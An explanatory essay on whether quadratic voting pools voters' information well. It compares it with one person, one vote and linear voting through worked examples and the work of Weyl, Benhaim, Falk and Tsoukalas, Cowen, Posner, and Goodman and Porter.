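People do seem to behave somewhat like this. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) reports an experiment in which participants acted as if they knew about the curse, though they did not adjust for it fully. It also reports that turnout, margins of victory and the quality of decisions were all close to what Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts. But McMurray cites an experiment by Esponda and Vespa in which people failed to reason strategically in an even simpler setting.

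The mechanism also depends on voters recognizing how little they know and trusting that other voters share their aims. In McMurray's model, overconfidence leads more people to vote, and so do conflicts of interest, because people have less reason to defer to an expert with different aims. Overconfidence would keep the dowser, whose confidence is 0.9, from abstaining.

### What a richer ballot can carry

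Weyl argues that quadratic voting should pool information better than one person, one vote, because the number of votes a person casts can carry more information than a yes or a no. His argument builds on a result about voters with a common goal. Austen-Smith and Banks, in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, had shown that such voters can go wrong if each backs the option she thinks better, as the less informed hiker at the fork did. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, showed that the group can still do well.

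He reasons that the way of voting that gives the group its best chance of being right is an equilibrium. If one voter could raise that chance by voting differently, that way of voting would not be the best. And since she wants only what the group wants, she has no other reason to vote differently.

Suppose the hikers could cast any number of votes for free, including fractions. If four of them cast votes equal to their log-odds weights, the resulting lead measures the strength of their combined evidence. The fifth wants to overturn this lead if her evidence is stronger and leave it alone if her evidence is weaker. She can do this by casting votes equal to her own log-odds weight. If she cast more, she would sometimes overrule stronger evidence than hers.

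This changes how voters should use credits that expire. When the residents wanted different things, each had a reason to cast all ten votes on the footbridge. If they all want only to know whether the bridge is safe, a neighbour who knows little has a reason to cast fewer votes, even if she has nothing else to spend her credits on.

Under quadratic voting, people can cast one vote each, as under one person, one vote, or they can cast more or fewer. Weyl concludes that, with few exceptions, some equilibrium under quadratic voting pools information better than any equilibrium under one person, one vote. But voters can also get stuck in a bad equilibrium, as the five hikers did.

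Weyl acknowledges that payment causes another problem. A voter pays for her own votes, but everyone shares the benefit of a better decision, so she is tempted to buy too few. If all the voters halved their purchases, the result would be the same and they would spend a quarter as much. They could keep halving them, so there may be no equilibrium. Weyl expects that a little randomness in how the votes determine the result would solve this, though small groups might then make more mistakes.

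Voters can also have private interests alongside a common goal. One person, one vote can still pool information in a large electorate if some well-informed people have almost no private interest in the result, because they vote according to what they know. Weyl credits this finding to later work by Feddersen and Pesendorfer. If everyone has a strong private interest, nobody votes this way. Under quadratic voting, people with private interests can still buy more or fewer votes depending on what they know, without changing sides.

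Weyl gives an example in which a proposal will make everyone better off by one unit or worse off by one unit, and nobody knows which. Each voter also privately gains or loses one unit from it, with equal probability. Each gets a hint about the common effect, which is right more than half the time. A voter with a private loss ends up with either nothing or a loss of two, so she can never gain from the proposal. Under one person, one vote, she opposes it regardless of her hint, and a voter with a private gain supports it regardless of his. The hints therefore don't affect the result, which is no better than a coin toss.

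Now suppose voters can buy votes and the hints are right 60 percent of the time. A voter with a private loss expects to lose 0.8 units if her hint is favourable and 1.2 if it is unfavourable. If everyone sees the same fixed probability of being pivotal, she buys votes in proportion to her expected loss. Suppose there are 10,000 voters, and each buys one vote per unit she expects to gain or lose. Their private interests mostly cancel out, and one side is typically left about 100 votes ahead. The hints shift each voter's total by only 0.2 votes, but together they add about 400 votes to the correct side.

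Weyl's calculation gives information less influence because it accounts for what voters could infer from a close result about the common effect. The influence of a hint on each person's votes, relative to her private interest, falls with the cube root of the number of voters, to roughly a hundredth with a million voters. Even so, these small effects add up to a lead of about 10,000 votes, against random variation of about 1,000, so the right side almost always wins.

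This is more of a sketch than a proof, since Weyl conjectures that an equilibrium of this kind exists and then roughly checks whether it is consistent. His set-up gives the common effect only two possible values, but his calculation treats it as varying continuously and staying close to zero. He also built the example to show quadratic voting succeeding where one person, one vote fails, so it doesn't show how often that happens. Weyl describes his treatment of common values as covering "only one extremely special limiting case", and he says that none of his models let voters talk beforehand or choose how much to learn.

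The version published in 2017 does not develop the argument further. Common values no longer appear in the abstract or the appendices, and the reference list includes neither Condorcet nor McLennan. It is hard to dispute the basic point that a ballot with more possible answers can carry more information. It is less clear whether voters who pay for their votes would use such a ballot well, and under other assumptions quadratic voting can do worse than linear voting.

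### Voters who share a source

All of these formulas assume that people's mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that the four less informed hikers took their opinions from the same map, which is right 60 percent of the time. They then have only one piece of evidence among them, so the four together should get the same weight as one person who is right 60 percent of the time.

With one vote each, the four map readers always decide the result, and the group's chance of being right falls from 78.6 to 60 percent. With votes proportional to 2p − 1, they tie with the informed hiker whenever they disagree with her, and the chance falls from 89.5 to 75 percent. The small shortfall in her votes hardly mattered when the others erred independently, but now it lowers the group's chance by 15 percentage points. Log-odds weights still give 90 percent, but only because four readers are too few to outweigh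 her. Six would outvote her under those weights too.

Quadratic voting does not correct for this. Each reader buys the votes that her own confidence justifies, and she may not know that the others used the same map.

Weyl has since made an argument that seems to bear on the problem in *⿻ Voting*, a chapter of *Plurality*, the book he wrote with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and others. When 10,000 people vote independently, their votes mostly cancel out, typically leaving a lead of about 100, while one person with 10,000 votes casts them all the same way. Weyl and Tang infer that the votes a person or group gets should grow with the square root of their stake. They present quadratic voting as one application of this principle, since a person's votes are the square root of what she spends.

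The arithmetic is right for people who vote at random but not for people who know something. If 10,000 independent voters each have a 0.6 chance of being right, the right side leads by 2,000 votes on average, and this lead grows in proportion to the number of voters. Their combined evidence is worth 10,000 times that of one such voter. If they all copied a single source, their combined evidence would be worth no more than one voter's. The square root gives 100 times, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second. It may be about right for some intermediate degree of overlap in voters' evidence, but the argument gives no reason to expect that degree in practice.

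Part of the argument is doubtful even for random voters. *Plurality* claims that doubling a party's votes will typically more than double its power. If power means the chance of deciding the result, the opposite is closer to the truth. Among 10,000 people who vote at random, doubling a bloc from 10 votes to 20 raises its chance of deciding the result from about 8 percent to about 16 percent, but doubling it from 100 to 200 raises the chance only from 68 percent to 95 percent.

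The square-root principle comes from Lionel Penrose, who in 1946 considered how many votes each country should have in an international council. In *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, Kirsch and Langner (2012) derive the weights that make a council's decisions match a popular vote as closely as possible. If voters in different countries vote independently of one another, each delegate's weight should equal the expected margin of victory at home, because the losing side's votes cancel out an equal number on the winning side. When people within a country also vote independently, this margin grows with the square root of the population, so a country with four times as many people should have twice the weight.

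The result changes when people in the same country influence one another or share a belief. Kirsch (2006), in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, stresses that the law assumes independent voters within each country. In Kirsch and Langner's model of a common national belief, the margin grows in proportion to the population, so a country with four times as many people should have four times the weight. If countries share the belief, almost all distributions of weights work about equally well. *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System* (2021) covers weaker influences, both within and between groups, and finds that each group's weight should be a constant plus a term proportional to the square root of its population.

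In these models, a shared opinion is a reason to give a large country more weight, whereas the hikers' shared map was a reason to give its readers less, because the two groups have different aims. A council that should match public opinion has to count everyone who holds an opinion, wherever they got it, while a group looking for the truth should count each piece of evidence once. Penrose's law addressed the first problem, and it gives little support to a square-root rule for the second.

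Weyl and Tang accept that their rule is best only if each voter is completely unified and has no connection with the others. For other cases, Plurality suggests "correlation discounting", which would reduce the combined weight of people with close social ties. This is closer to what the hikers need, but the discount has to apply to shared sources, not to agreement alone. Two independent voters with a competence of 0.9 agree 82 percent of the time, while two with 0.6 agree only 52 percent, so a rule that discounted votes for agreement would reduce the weight of the best-informed voters most.

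Social ties are an imperfect guide too. Three engineers who have all read the same inspection report should together count for little more than one, but if each had inspected the bridge herself, they should count for nearly three. They might work in the same office in either case, so that tie wouldn't show how much weight they should have. Weyl and Tang also note that using social ties would require an identity system that records them.

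## When rising vote prices silence the better informed

Even voters who want the same result and make independent errors can reach the wrong decision if votes cost money, because the best-informed voter may not think it worth paying to outvote the rest. Alon Benhaim, Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas study this problem in *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance*, which compares quadratic voting with linear voting among people who share a goal. They have in mind online organisations that run on blockchains and let members vote with digital tokens. An earlier version of the work, *Study of Nash Equilibria in Blockchain Voting Systems* (Benhaim, 2022), gives the example of MakerDAO, whose members voted on whether to accept a new kind of collateral for the currency it issues. They all wanted a stable system but had limited information about which choice would provide it.

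### Two voters

In the model, one of two options is good and the other is bad. Each voter correctly identifies the good option with probability p, her competence. She gains her stake, u, if the group chooses the good option, and nothing otherwise. Everyone knows everyone else's stake and competence. Voters can buy any whole number of votes, including zero, and under linear voting each vote costs 1. Each voter's payment is split equally among the other voters. If the vote is tied, the group gets the bad option.

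Suppose Mara and Tom run a bakery and must choose between two ovens, one of which will soon break down. The good oven is worth 20 to each of them, where 1 is the price of a first vote. Mara's competence is 0.8 and Tom's is 0.65. Tom has cast one vote, and Mara is deciding how many to buy.

| Mara's votes | Chance of the good oven | Worth to Mara | After paying, linear | After paying, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
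| 0 | 65% | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 1 | 52% | 10.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 80% | 16 | 14 | 12 |

One vote from Mara would make things worse, because she and Tom would tie whenever they disagreed, and a tie gets them the bad oven. With two votes, she decides alone, which gains her 20 × 0.15 = 3 and costs her 2 under linear voting or 4 under quadratic voting. She therefore outvotes Tom under linear voting but doesn't vote under quadratic voting. Tom has no reason to withdraw his vote either, because with no votes cast they would tie and get the bad oven. So quadratic voting, unlike linear voting, has an equilibrium in which the less informed partner decides alone.

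Both rules also have a good equilibrium, in which Mara casts one vote and Tom casts none. Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas call quadratic voting worse in a case like this because it allows an extra, worse equilibrium, but they do not show that voters would end up there.

With two voters, the rules lead to different choices when the better-informed voter's competence exceeds the other's by between 2/u and 4/u, where u is her stake. For Mara, that range is 10 to 20 percentage points. If the gap is smaller, two votes are not worth buying under either rule, and if it is larger, they are worth buying under both.

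Higher stakes narrow this range. If the oven were worth 1,000 to Mara, the gap would have to be between 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points. In the bad equilibrium she never loses more than 4, the price of the two votes she declined to buy. Tom could lose much more. If the oven were worth 1,000 to him and only 20 to her, she would still refuse to pay 4 for a gain of 3, and he would lose 150 from the worse decision. The rule therefore does the most harm when the best-informed person has little at stake and the others have a lot.

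### Three voters

In equilibrium with three voters, nobody votes, one person decides alone, or the majority decides. Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas prove that the majority is always more accurate than either of the two less informed voters alone. Selling votes can therefore improve on one vote each only if the best-informed voter is more accurate than the majority, which happens when her log-odds weight exceeds the other two voters' weights combined.

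For example, in a group of three, a voter who is right 90 percent of the time should decide alone if the other two are each right 60 percent of the time, because the majority would be right only 79 percent of the time. If the other two are each right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right 93 percent of the time, and neither linear nor quadratic voting can do better than giving each voter one vote. The same is true whenever all three are equally competent.

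In this comparison, everyone must vote under one person, one vote. If they were free to abstain, the two voters at 0.6 could leave the decision to the expert.

Selling votes does not guarantee that the expert decides, even when she should. Suppose three voters, who are right with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, each have a stake of 40. Under quadratic voting, it is an equilibrium for each to cast one vote. The expert would need three votes to overrule the other two, which would cost her 8 more and gain her only 4.3. Under linear voting, three votes would cost her only 2 more, so she would buy them. But the other two can prevent this by casting three votes each, and that is also an equilibrium. Under both rules, either the expert or the majority may end up deciding.

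Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas prove that, by their definition, linear voting is never worse than quadratic voting when all three voters have equal stakes. In their example where it is better, the voters' competences are 0.97, 0.95 and 0.88, and each stake is 125. Under both rules, the majority can decide, with a 98.9 percent chance of being right, or the best-informed voter can decide alone, with a 97 percent chance. Only quadratic voting also allows the second-best-informed voter to decide alone, with a 95 percent chance. The best outcome is therefore the same under both rules, but the worst is two percentage points lower under quadratic voting.

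This kind of bad equilibrium can occur in a group of any size. A less informed voter casts a single vote, and outvoting her takes two votes, which cost 4. Nobody else gains enough from outvoting her to pay that, although somebody would have paid 2.

### Large electorates and free-riding

Benhaim's dissertation concludes that linear and quadratic voting perform about equally well in a large electorate, because the crowd as a whole knows more than any one member. But its model requires everyone to cast at least one vote. The 2025 model allows people to abstain, so they can free-ride on other voters' information. Each person wants the group to decide well but would rather someone else paid for the votes.

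Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas show that this limits how many people vote, however large the electorate is. Suppose all voters have the same stake and competence, and those who vote cast one vote each. Then the number of people voting in equilibrium cannot exceed

ln(2up)/(2ε²) + 2,

where ε is the amount by which p exceeds one half. With a stake of 20 and a competence of 0.65, the limit is about 74 people, whether the electorate has a thousand members or a million.

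The formula gives only an upper limit, and the exact number of voters in this example is 19. A twentieth voter would make a tie possible, and with 21 voters, any one vote would be too unlikely to matter to justify its price. The 19 voters are right 91 percent of the time. If a coin toss decides ties, a vote is worth even less, so at most three people vote, and they are right 72 percent of the time. A large electorate in which everyone had to vote would almost certainly be right.

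McMurray showed that abstention can help when voting is free, because the least informed voters are the ones who abstain. Here, people abstain to avoid paying, so the group also loses information it could have used.

*On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2025) also finds that people tend to abstain. It studies elections in which voting is a greater burden for some people than for others. In the standard model, as the population grows, only people for whom voting is no burden take part. If people expect their influence to shrink more slowly, more of them vote and the election is nearly tied. Depending on the conditions, either the candidate most people prefer almost certainly wins, or each candidate is equally likely to win.

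*Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment in which people voting in groups learned to free-ride over repeated rounds. When voting was free, abstainers received 3.5 units less from their group's institution than active voters did. When a vote cost 1 unit, they received about the same as active voters, and when it cost 3, they received 1.8 units more. In the groups with costly voting, abstention grew faster after rounds in which abstainers had done better. The experiment tested cooperation rather than the search for a right answer, but the temptation to free-ride is the same in both.

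People can free-ride on others' research even when votes cost nothing. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (2022) analyses a group of one expert and two non-experts, who share a goal and can pay to become better informed. There is always an equilibrium in which only the expert votes and nobody pays to learn. There is also one in which the non-experts vote, and pay to learn if it is cheap enough.

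A first whole vote costs 1 under both linear and quadratic voting, so free-riding affects both in these examples and does not explain why Mara would outvote Tom under one rule but not the other.

### What happens in a tie

Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas count every tie as a failure in their model, an assumption they borrow from cryptography, where researchers often plan for the worst case. An attacker could easily tip a tied vote the wrong way. Counting ties as failures may be a sensible precaution for an online organisation that holds other people's money, but two bakers would more naturally settle a tie by tossing a coin.

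If a coin toss breaks ties, it is worthwhile for Mara to match Tom's single vote. When they agree, their shared choice wins, and when they disagree, each has an even chance of getting their way. The chance of a good oven is then the average of 0.8 and 0.65, or 72.5 percent. Compared with leaving the decision to Tom, Mara gains 20 × 0.075 = 1.5. Her first vote costs 1 under either rule, so she buys it. Tom's vote now lowers the chance of a good oven, because without it Mara would decide alone and be right 80 percent of the time. He therefore withdraws it, and they reach the good equilibrium under both rules.

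The same thing happens for any stakes and competences in the range where the rules were supposed to differ. Matching Tom gives Mara half the gain of outvoting him and costs half what outvoting him costs under linear voting. So if she would outvote him under linear voting, she would at least match him under quadratic voting. In symbols, she would pay 2 to outvote him if u(p₁ − p₂) > 2, and 1 to match him if u(p₁ − p₂)/2 > 1, which is the same condition.

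Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas say that their result holds under other ways of breaking ties, but their proof for a fair coin toss contains a mistake. In Lemma 9 of their online appendix, they correctly state that Tom can decide alone only if the gap in competence is at most 2/u. In Lemma 10, they assume a gap of at least 2/u and conclude that he can still decide alone under quadratic voting, without checking whether Mara would match him. The two lemmas contradict each other except when the gap is exactly 2/u, where Mara is indifferent. Once the condition from Lemma 9 is restored, the two-voter game has the same equilibria under both rules.

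The mistake first appears in a part of the appendix about keeping the status quo in a tie, assuming the status quo is as likely to be good as bad. The appendix treats this rule as equivalent to a coin toss, but Mara can do even better by matching Tom only when she favours the status quo. A tie then gives her the result she wants, so she gains 3 for a price of 1.

The appendix also considers ties that turn out well with some probability τ. The lemma for this case does include the missing condition, but Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas do not discuss how restrictive it is. If Mara matches Tom, the chance of a good oven is 0.52 + 0.41τ, so she prefers to stay out only if τ is below about 0.44. This limit varies with the stakes and competences but is never above one half. With two voters, then, quadratic voting is worse than linear voting only if ties turn out badly more than half the time.

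The three-voter example with competences of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.88 has the same weakness. If a coin toss decides ties, the best-informed voter can match the second-best at a price of 1 and gain 1.25, so the second-best can no longer decide alone.

### Whole votes and compulsory votes

The result also depends on votes being sold only in whole numbers. If Mara could buy 1.1 votes, she could outvote Tom at a cost of 1.21 under quadratic voting, less than half of what the decision is worth to her.

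Selling smaller units to everyone can even reverse the comparison between linear and quadratic voting. Suppose the smallest unit is a quarter of a vote, and v votes still cost v under linear voting and v² under quadratic voting. Tom casts a quarter of a vote, and Mara needs half a vote to beat him. Half a vote costs 0.5 under linear voting and 0.25 under quadratic voting, so if overruling him is worth 0.4 to her, she does it only under quadratic voting. Although the rising price makes large numbers of votes expensive, it makes small fractions cheap, so a voter with a little information can afford to contribute it, which should reduce free-riding too.

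Shareholder voting provides a related argument for fractional votes. In *Voting in Shareholders Meetings*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues (2021) show that giving shareholders more ways to divide their votes leads to better decisions, whoever holds the shares and whoever has the information. Decisions are fully efficient only if shareholders can divide their votes as finely as they like.

In Benhaim's earlier version, where nobody can abstain, neither rule is better for every pair of voters. Tom now needs two votes to get his way against Mara's one. Suppose his competence is 0.72, the other figures are unchanged and ties still fail. Under linear voting he is willing to buy the second vote, and Mara would have to buy three to overrule him, which is not worth it to her. Under quadratic voting, the second vote is slightly too expensive for Tom, and the only equilibrium is the one in which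 Mara decides. Rising prices can restrain a less informed voter as well as a better-informed one. (The dissertation's own list of equilibria overlooks the possibility of buying a third vote, but its conclusion that neither rule is always better still holds.)

### Talking before the vote

Mara and Tom could avoid the bad equilibrium by talking to each other. If Mara votes alone, she gets 15 and Tom gets 17, including the payment he receives from her. If Tom votes alone, Mara gets 14 and Tom gets 12. Both prefer that Mara vote alone, so if they agree on it, neither has a reason to break the agreement. This is true throughout the range in which the rules differ.

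They would not even need to talk if one voted first and the other could see the result. If Tom went first, he would cast no votes, knowing that Mara would step in. If Mara went first, she would cast one vote, because otherwise Tom would decide.

Both solutions require Tom to accept that Mara knows more, and the model assumes that he does. The neighbours of the engineer who inspected the footbridge might not accept this, and the dowser, who is sure of his powers, certainly would not. In a large organisation, people may not know each other at all. The model is easiest to solve when competence is public knowledge, but then the group could also avoid the problem by letting the best-informed person decide or by weighting everyone's votes by competence.

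### Voters who will not step aside

Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas's basic idea is more persuasive when less informed people vote regardless of what others do, perhaps because they are overconfident or think voting is a duty.

In this version of the footbridge example, all the residents want to know whether the bridge is safe. Eleven neighbours have a competence of 0.6 each and always cast one vote each. The engineer has a competence of 0.95 and a stake of 100, and she pays for her votes with money. A coin toss decides ties.

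| Engineer's votes | Chance the town is right | Her expected gain after paying, linear | Her expected gain after paying, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.3% | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| 1 | 81.8% | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| 2 | 88.2% | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| 3 | 91.0% | 88.0 | 82.0 |
| 4 | 93.7% | 89.7 | 77.7 |
| 5 | 94.4% | 89.4 | 69.4 |

She buys four votes under linear voting and two under quadratic voting, so the town is right about 94 percent of the time with linear voting and 88 percent with quadratic voting. This difference does not depend on treating ties as failures. It would also remain if she could buy fractions of a vote, because she would then buy slightly more than three votes under linear voting and slightly more than one under quadratic voting, with the same effect on the result.

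Here the rising price keeps an informed voter from using what she knows, as in premise 2 of the three-step argument. Judged by log-odds, she should ideally have about seven times a neighbour's weight. She falls short of that under both rules, but by more under quadratic voting. With a stake of 1,000, she would buy four votes under quadratic voting, and the town would be right 93.7 percent of the time, compared with six votes and 95 percent under linear voting. The harm is therefore greatest when the expert's stake is modest compared with the price of votes.

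Under quadratic voting, going from two votes to four would cost the engineer an extra 12 but gain her only 5.5. If all twelve residents have the same stake, the extra votes would gain them about 66 in total. Her neighbours would therefore benefit from paying for those votes, if they knew to back her.

The price would not hold her back if her voting credits had no other use, because she would spend them all.

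### Why this does not contradict Weyl

Weyl can be right that quadratic voting pools information better than one person, one vote, even if it sometimes does worse than linear voting.

The bakery shows how, if ties fail as in the original model. When each partner has to cast exactly one vote, they get the good oven 52 percent of the time. Under linear voting they get it 80 percent of the time. Under quadratic voting the figure is 80 percent in the good equilibrium and 65 percent in the bad one. So even the bad equilibrium under quadratic voting is better than one vote each, though worse than linear voting. (With a coin toss for ties, one vote each gives 72.5 percent, and the bad equilibrium no longer exists.)

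The two arguments also concern different equilibria. Weyl's is about the best equilibrium under quadratic voting, while the case against the rule in the bakery example depends entirely on an extra equilibrium, which is the worst one. Someone who expects voters to reach the best equilibrium will care more about Weyl's result, and someone designing a rule for strangers or to withstand attackers may care more about the worst.

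Weyl's argument relies on people casting more votes when their evidence is stronger, but in the model of Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas, a voter's evidence always has the same strength. She casts the same number of votes whichever option it favours, and the group learns something new only from the direction of her vote. The model therefore leaves out the main advantage Weyl claims for quadratic voting.

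The result does not support linear voting in general either. Many blockchain organisations weight votes in proportion to tokens, and Chainscore Labs takes this as its standard. But two of the three researchers, Tsoukalas and Falk, had earlier concluded in *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing* (2018) that this weighting generally discourages people from voting truthfully and makes the group's predictions less accurate, unless users are strategic enough to see through the rule. Accuracy falls further as token holdings become more unequal among truthful voters.

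## Whether the rule encourages intense minorities and organised groups

A voting rule can change people's preferences and knowledge over the years, though theories of voting usually treat both as fixed before the vote. When people can buy extra votes on a question, they have new reasons to join a campaign, raise money for it or find out whether it is right.

### Cowen's objection

The economist Tyler Cowen based an objection on this in a January 2015 Marginal Revolution blog post, *My thoughts on quadratic voting and politics as education*. He welcomed Lalley and Weyl's rule as a rare new idea in economics but doubted that economic efficiency was the right test for a political system.

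Cowen thinks politics should encourage better and more reasonable preferences and build a lasting consensus, rather than only turn existing preferences into decisions. He calls this "politics as education". Ordinary elections help because citizens can easily see who won and why, and which values have gained or lost support.

Cowen says that, like David Hume, he is more afraid of intense minorities than not. He would gladly see same-sex marriage legal throughout the United States, but he asks whether there was any chance that Lalley and Weyl would have opened with the anti-abortion movement as their example instead. He observes that social pressures in the successful Nordic democracies discourage extremism, though he concedes that American extremism has produced some good ideas, including environmentalism.

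Cowen's last premise is that quadratic voting would encourage such minorities. They will find it easier to recruit and raise money if they can buy influence, whereas groups near the centre have the advantage when influence depends on persuading other people. He ends by saying that he doesn't yet know whether the rule is a good idea but sees no particular reason why it should be.

The Nordic comparison is weak evidence about voting rules. Neither the Nordic countries nor the United States sells votes, so something else must explain their different levels of extremism.

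Simple arithmetic gives the last premise better support. Under one person, one vote, a supporter who becomes twice as passionate is more likely to turn out but still has only one vote. Under quadratic voting with money, she buys twice as many votes. A campaign with 1,000 supporters can therefore double its votes by finding 1,000 similar supporters or by making the existing ones twice as passionate. Equal credit budgets limit this, because nobody with 100 credits can cast more than ten votes on a question.

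### Posner's replies

Posner answered that when majority rule shuts minorities out, they turn to civil disobedience, marches, strikes and boycotts, and get their way by making life miserable for the majority. Quadratic voting lets them buy votes instead, and their payments partly compensate everyone else. Posner and Weyl similarly argue that revolutions and coups are so destructive that a rule that maximises total value would avoid provoking them, whereas a narrow majority might risk one for the chance to seize the other side's property.

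Posner also doubts that minorities would stop trying to persuade people, because extra votes soon become expensive. Suppose 1,000 campaigners already have five votes each. A sixth vote each would cost them $11,000 in total, but 1,000 new supporters could cast one vote each for a total of $1,000.

Cowen might also mean that the rule would turn moderates into extremists. Posner replies that there are no good theories of how preferences change. People who always lose may drop their views, but he thinks they are just as likely to give up on the political system.

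These replies mostly concern the premise that quadratic voting encourages intense minorities. The point about disruption identifies a drawback of majority rule that Cowen left out, but Posner has no data showing that people who can buy votes protest less, and a movement could buy votes and protest too. The point about prices shows that persuasion would remain worthwhile, but it does not answer Cowen's worry about recruitment. A new member's first vote costs less than an existing member's tenth, so groups have a reason to recruit.

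Posner does less to challenge Cowen's fear of intense minorities. He points out that nearly everyone has intense preferences about something. This makes it harder to treat people with such preferences as a dangerous class, but it doesn't show that they are usually right.

He barely addresses the premise about improving preferences. If nobody knows how preferences change, neither Cowen nor the advocates of quadratic voting can be confident about whether it would make them worse.

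Cowen and the critics who say quadratic voting punishes strong preferences can both be right, because Cowen compares the rule with one person, one vote, and the other critics compare it with linear voting. Quadratic voting gives intense voters more influence than one person, one vote does, but less than linear voting does.

### Why people stay ignorant

Votes also affect what people bother to learn. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that it can be rational for voters to remain ignorant.

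Suppose a city is voting on a flood barrier. A resident has no idea whether it would work, and the right decision is worth $1,000 more to her than the wrong one. If she spends a weekend reading engineering reports, she will be right 80 percent of the time. Her expected gain from getting her way then rises from zero to 1,000 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = $600. But if her vote has a one-in-10,000 chance of changing the result, the reading is worth only 6 cents to her. So she doesn't do it, and neither do her neighbours, even though they would all benefit if enough of them did.

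If the resident could cast ten votes, the reading would be worth 60 cents to her, which is still too little. In a smaller group, where each vote has a one-in-100 chance of mattering, it would be worth $6 with one vote and $60 with ten, and she might do it. Credits therefore give people some reason to study the questions they plan to concentrate their votes on, but only if they concentrate their votes more than others do. If everyone casts ten votes on the barrier, each vote is about a tenth as likely to matter, and she has no more reason to read than before.

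When voters pay with money, a large electorate may give them even less reason to become informed. In *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, Kaplow and Kominers (2016) imagine someone who would gain $10,000 from winning and whose vote has a one-in-a-million chance of mattering. One free vote is worth a cent to her. Under quadratic voting she should buy 0.005 of a vote for $0.000025. Her expected net gain is also $0.000025, so knowing which way to vote is worth almost nothing to her.

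The comparison assumes that a vote is equally likely to matter under both rules. If everybody bought such small fractions, each vote would be more likely to matter. Kaplow and Kominers doubt that everybody would, because people who vote from a sense of duty would probably round up to a whole vote for $1. If 250,000 of a million voters did so, the other 750,000 might cast only about 30,000 votes between them, and the result would be much the same as under one person, one vote.

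Even when everyone has one vote, people who care more may have more influence because they learn more. *Information Frictions and Opposed Political Interests* (Heese, 2022) studies majority elections in which voters can make an effort to learn what a policy would do. In one equilibrium, the side that makes the greater total effort wins, so a minority can win if it has enough at stake.

### Information from organised groups

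Unions, trade associations and campaign groups send their members political information that would take a long time to find alone. Goodman and Porter (2020) argue in *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?* that this is one reason quadratic voting is no more likely than one person, one vote to produce efficient decisions.

An organised group can convince its members, truthfully or not, that the result will be close, and they will then buy more votes than equally keen people on the other side. Goodman and Porter imagine that taxpayers think an extra vote has a two-in-a-million chance of deciding whether a public project goes ahead, while the project's beneficiaries think the chance is one in a million. The taxpayers then buy twice as many votes for every dollar at stake, so they can defeat any project whose benefits are less than twice its cost.

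Posner and Weyl argued that mistakes about the pivotal probability do little harm unless they are related to how much people stand to gain, and said they knew of no evidence for such a pattern. Goodman and Porter suggest that people with a lot at stake may be better organised, which is a reason to expect one. They did not measure how much the two sides' beliefs differ in practice.

Groups also tell their members how a policy would affect them. This can spread an expert's knowledge to people who would never read her report, but it can also spread a false claim to thousands of people, who may become confident without being better informed.

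Goodman and Porter add that quadratic voting favours concentrated interests when voting takes time or trouble. In their example, a proposal would lose 200 people $1.01 each and gain one person $100. Voting takes $1 worth of time and trouble, and each vote has a one-in-25 chance of changing the result. They say the 200 would defeat the proposal under one person, one vote, because $1.01 is more than $1. But a one-in-25 chance of saving $1.01 is worth only 4 cents, so the 200 would stay at home under either rule, and the proposal would pass.

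Kaplow and Kominers make a sounder argument for this point. Suppose people vote only if the gain they expect outweighs the trouble of voting. Under one person, one vote, turnout then rises in proportion to intensity, which makes up for the fact that ballots don't record it. Under quadratic voting, a voter's expected net gain rises with the square of her intensity, and so does her chance of turning out. If she turns out, she also buys votes in proportion to her intensity, so someone who cares twice as much has, on average, eight times the influence. Kaplow and Kominers do not expect this to matter much in practice, because most people who vote in large elections do so for social or moral reasons.

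Money gives organised groups a further advantage, because supporters can spend it on advertising as well as votes. Suppose a donor has $10,000 and advertising wins one extra vote for every $20. She could buy 100 votes for herself, but she does better to stop at ten, when another vote would cost about $20, and give the remaining $9,900 to the campaign, which wins 495 more. Someone with $50 does better to buy seven votes. Goodman and Porter point out that the result resembles collusion, with rich supporters in effect buying votes from others, although it is legal.

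This is the same shift towards persuasion that Posner counted in the rule's favour. Whether it educates anyone depends on what the advertisements say.

Goodman and Porter conclude that quadratic voting would improve decisions where concentrated interests have too little influence, as with gay rights, and worsen them where such interests have too much, as with government contractors.

### Ten people with one vote each

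Under quadratic voting, one person who casts ten votes pays 100. Ten people who cast one vote each pay 10 in total.

This is not a defect in itself. If each of the ten cares a tenth as much as the one, the two sides have equal amounts at stake and equal numbers of votes, as they should. It becomes a problem when the ten votes do not reflect what ten people want.

A property developer with $100 to spend could buy ten votes. If he kept $10 and secretly gave $10 each to nine neighbours who didn't care about the result, the ten of them could buy about 3.2 votes each, or 32 in total. Spreading the same spending over n people multiplies the number of votes by √n. If he paid the neighbours to cast one vote each, he would escape the rising price. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) makes this point about secret vote buying in general. Posner and Weyl accept that buying votes from other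 people would have to remain illegal.

A person can also pose as several people. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) describes this problem on blockchains where anyone can open any number of anonymous accounts. Someone with 10,000 tokens in one account has 100 votes, but if she divides them equally among 100 accounts, she has 1,000. If she puts one token in each of 10,000 accounts, she has 10,000 votes, as she would under linear voting. A town with a reliable electoral roll can prevent this.

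Equal credit budgets do not prevent people from trading votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) considers two voters who each care about a different project. With 100 credits each, they can each give their own project ten votes. If they both spend 50 credits on each project instead, each project gets about 14 votes.

Even opponents can gain by making a deal. Georgescu and colleagues show that members of a group can cancel their opposing votes without changing the net total. If one member would cast five votes for a proposal and another three against, they can agree that the first will cast two and the second none. The proposal still has a net two votes in favour, and the two members together have saved 30 credits to use on other questions.

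### Why a group's advantage keeps growing

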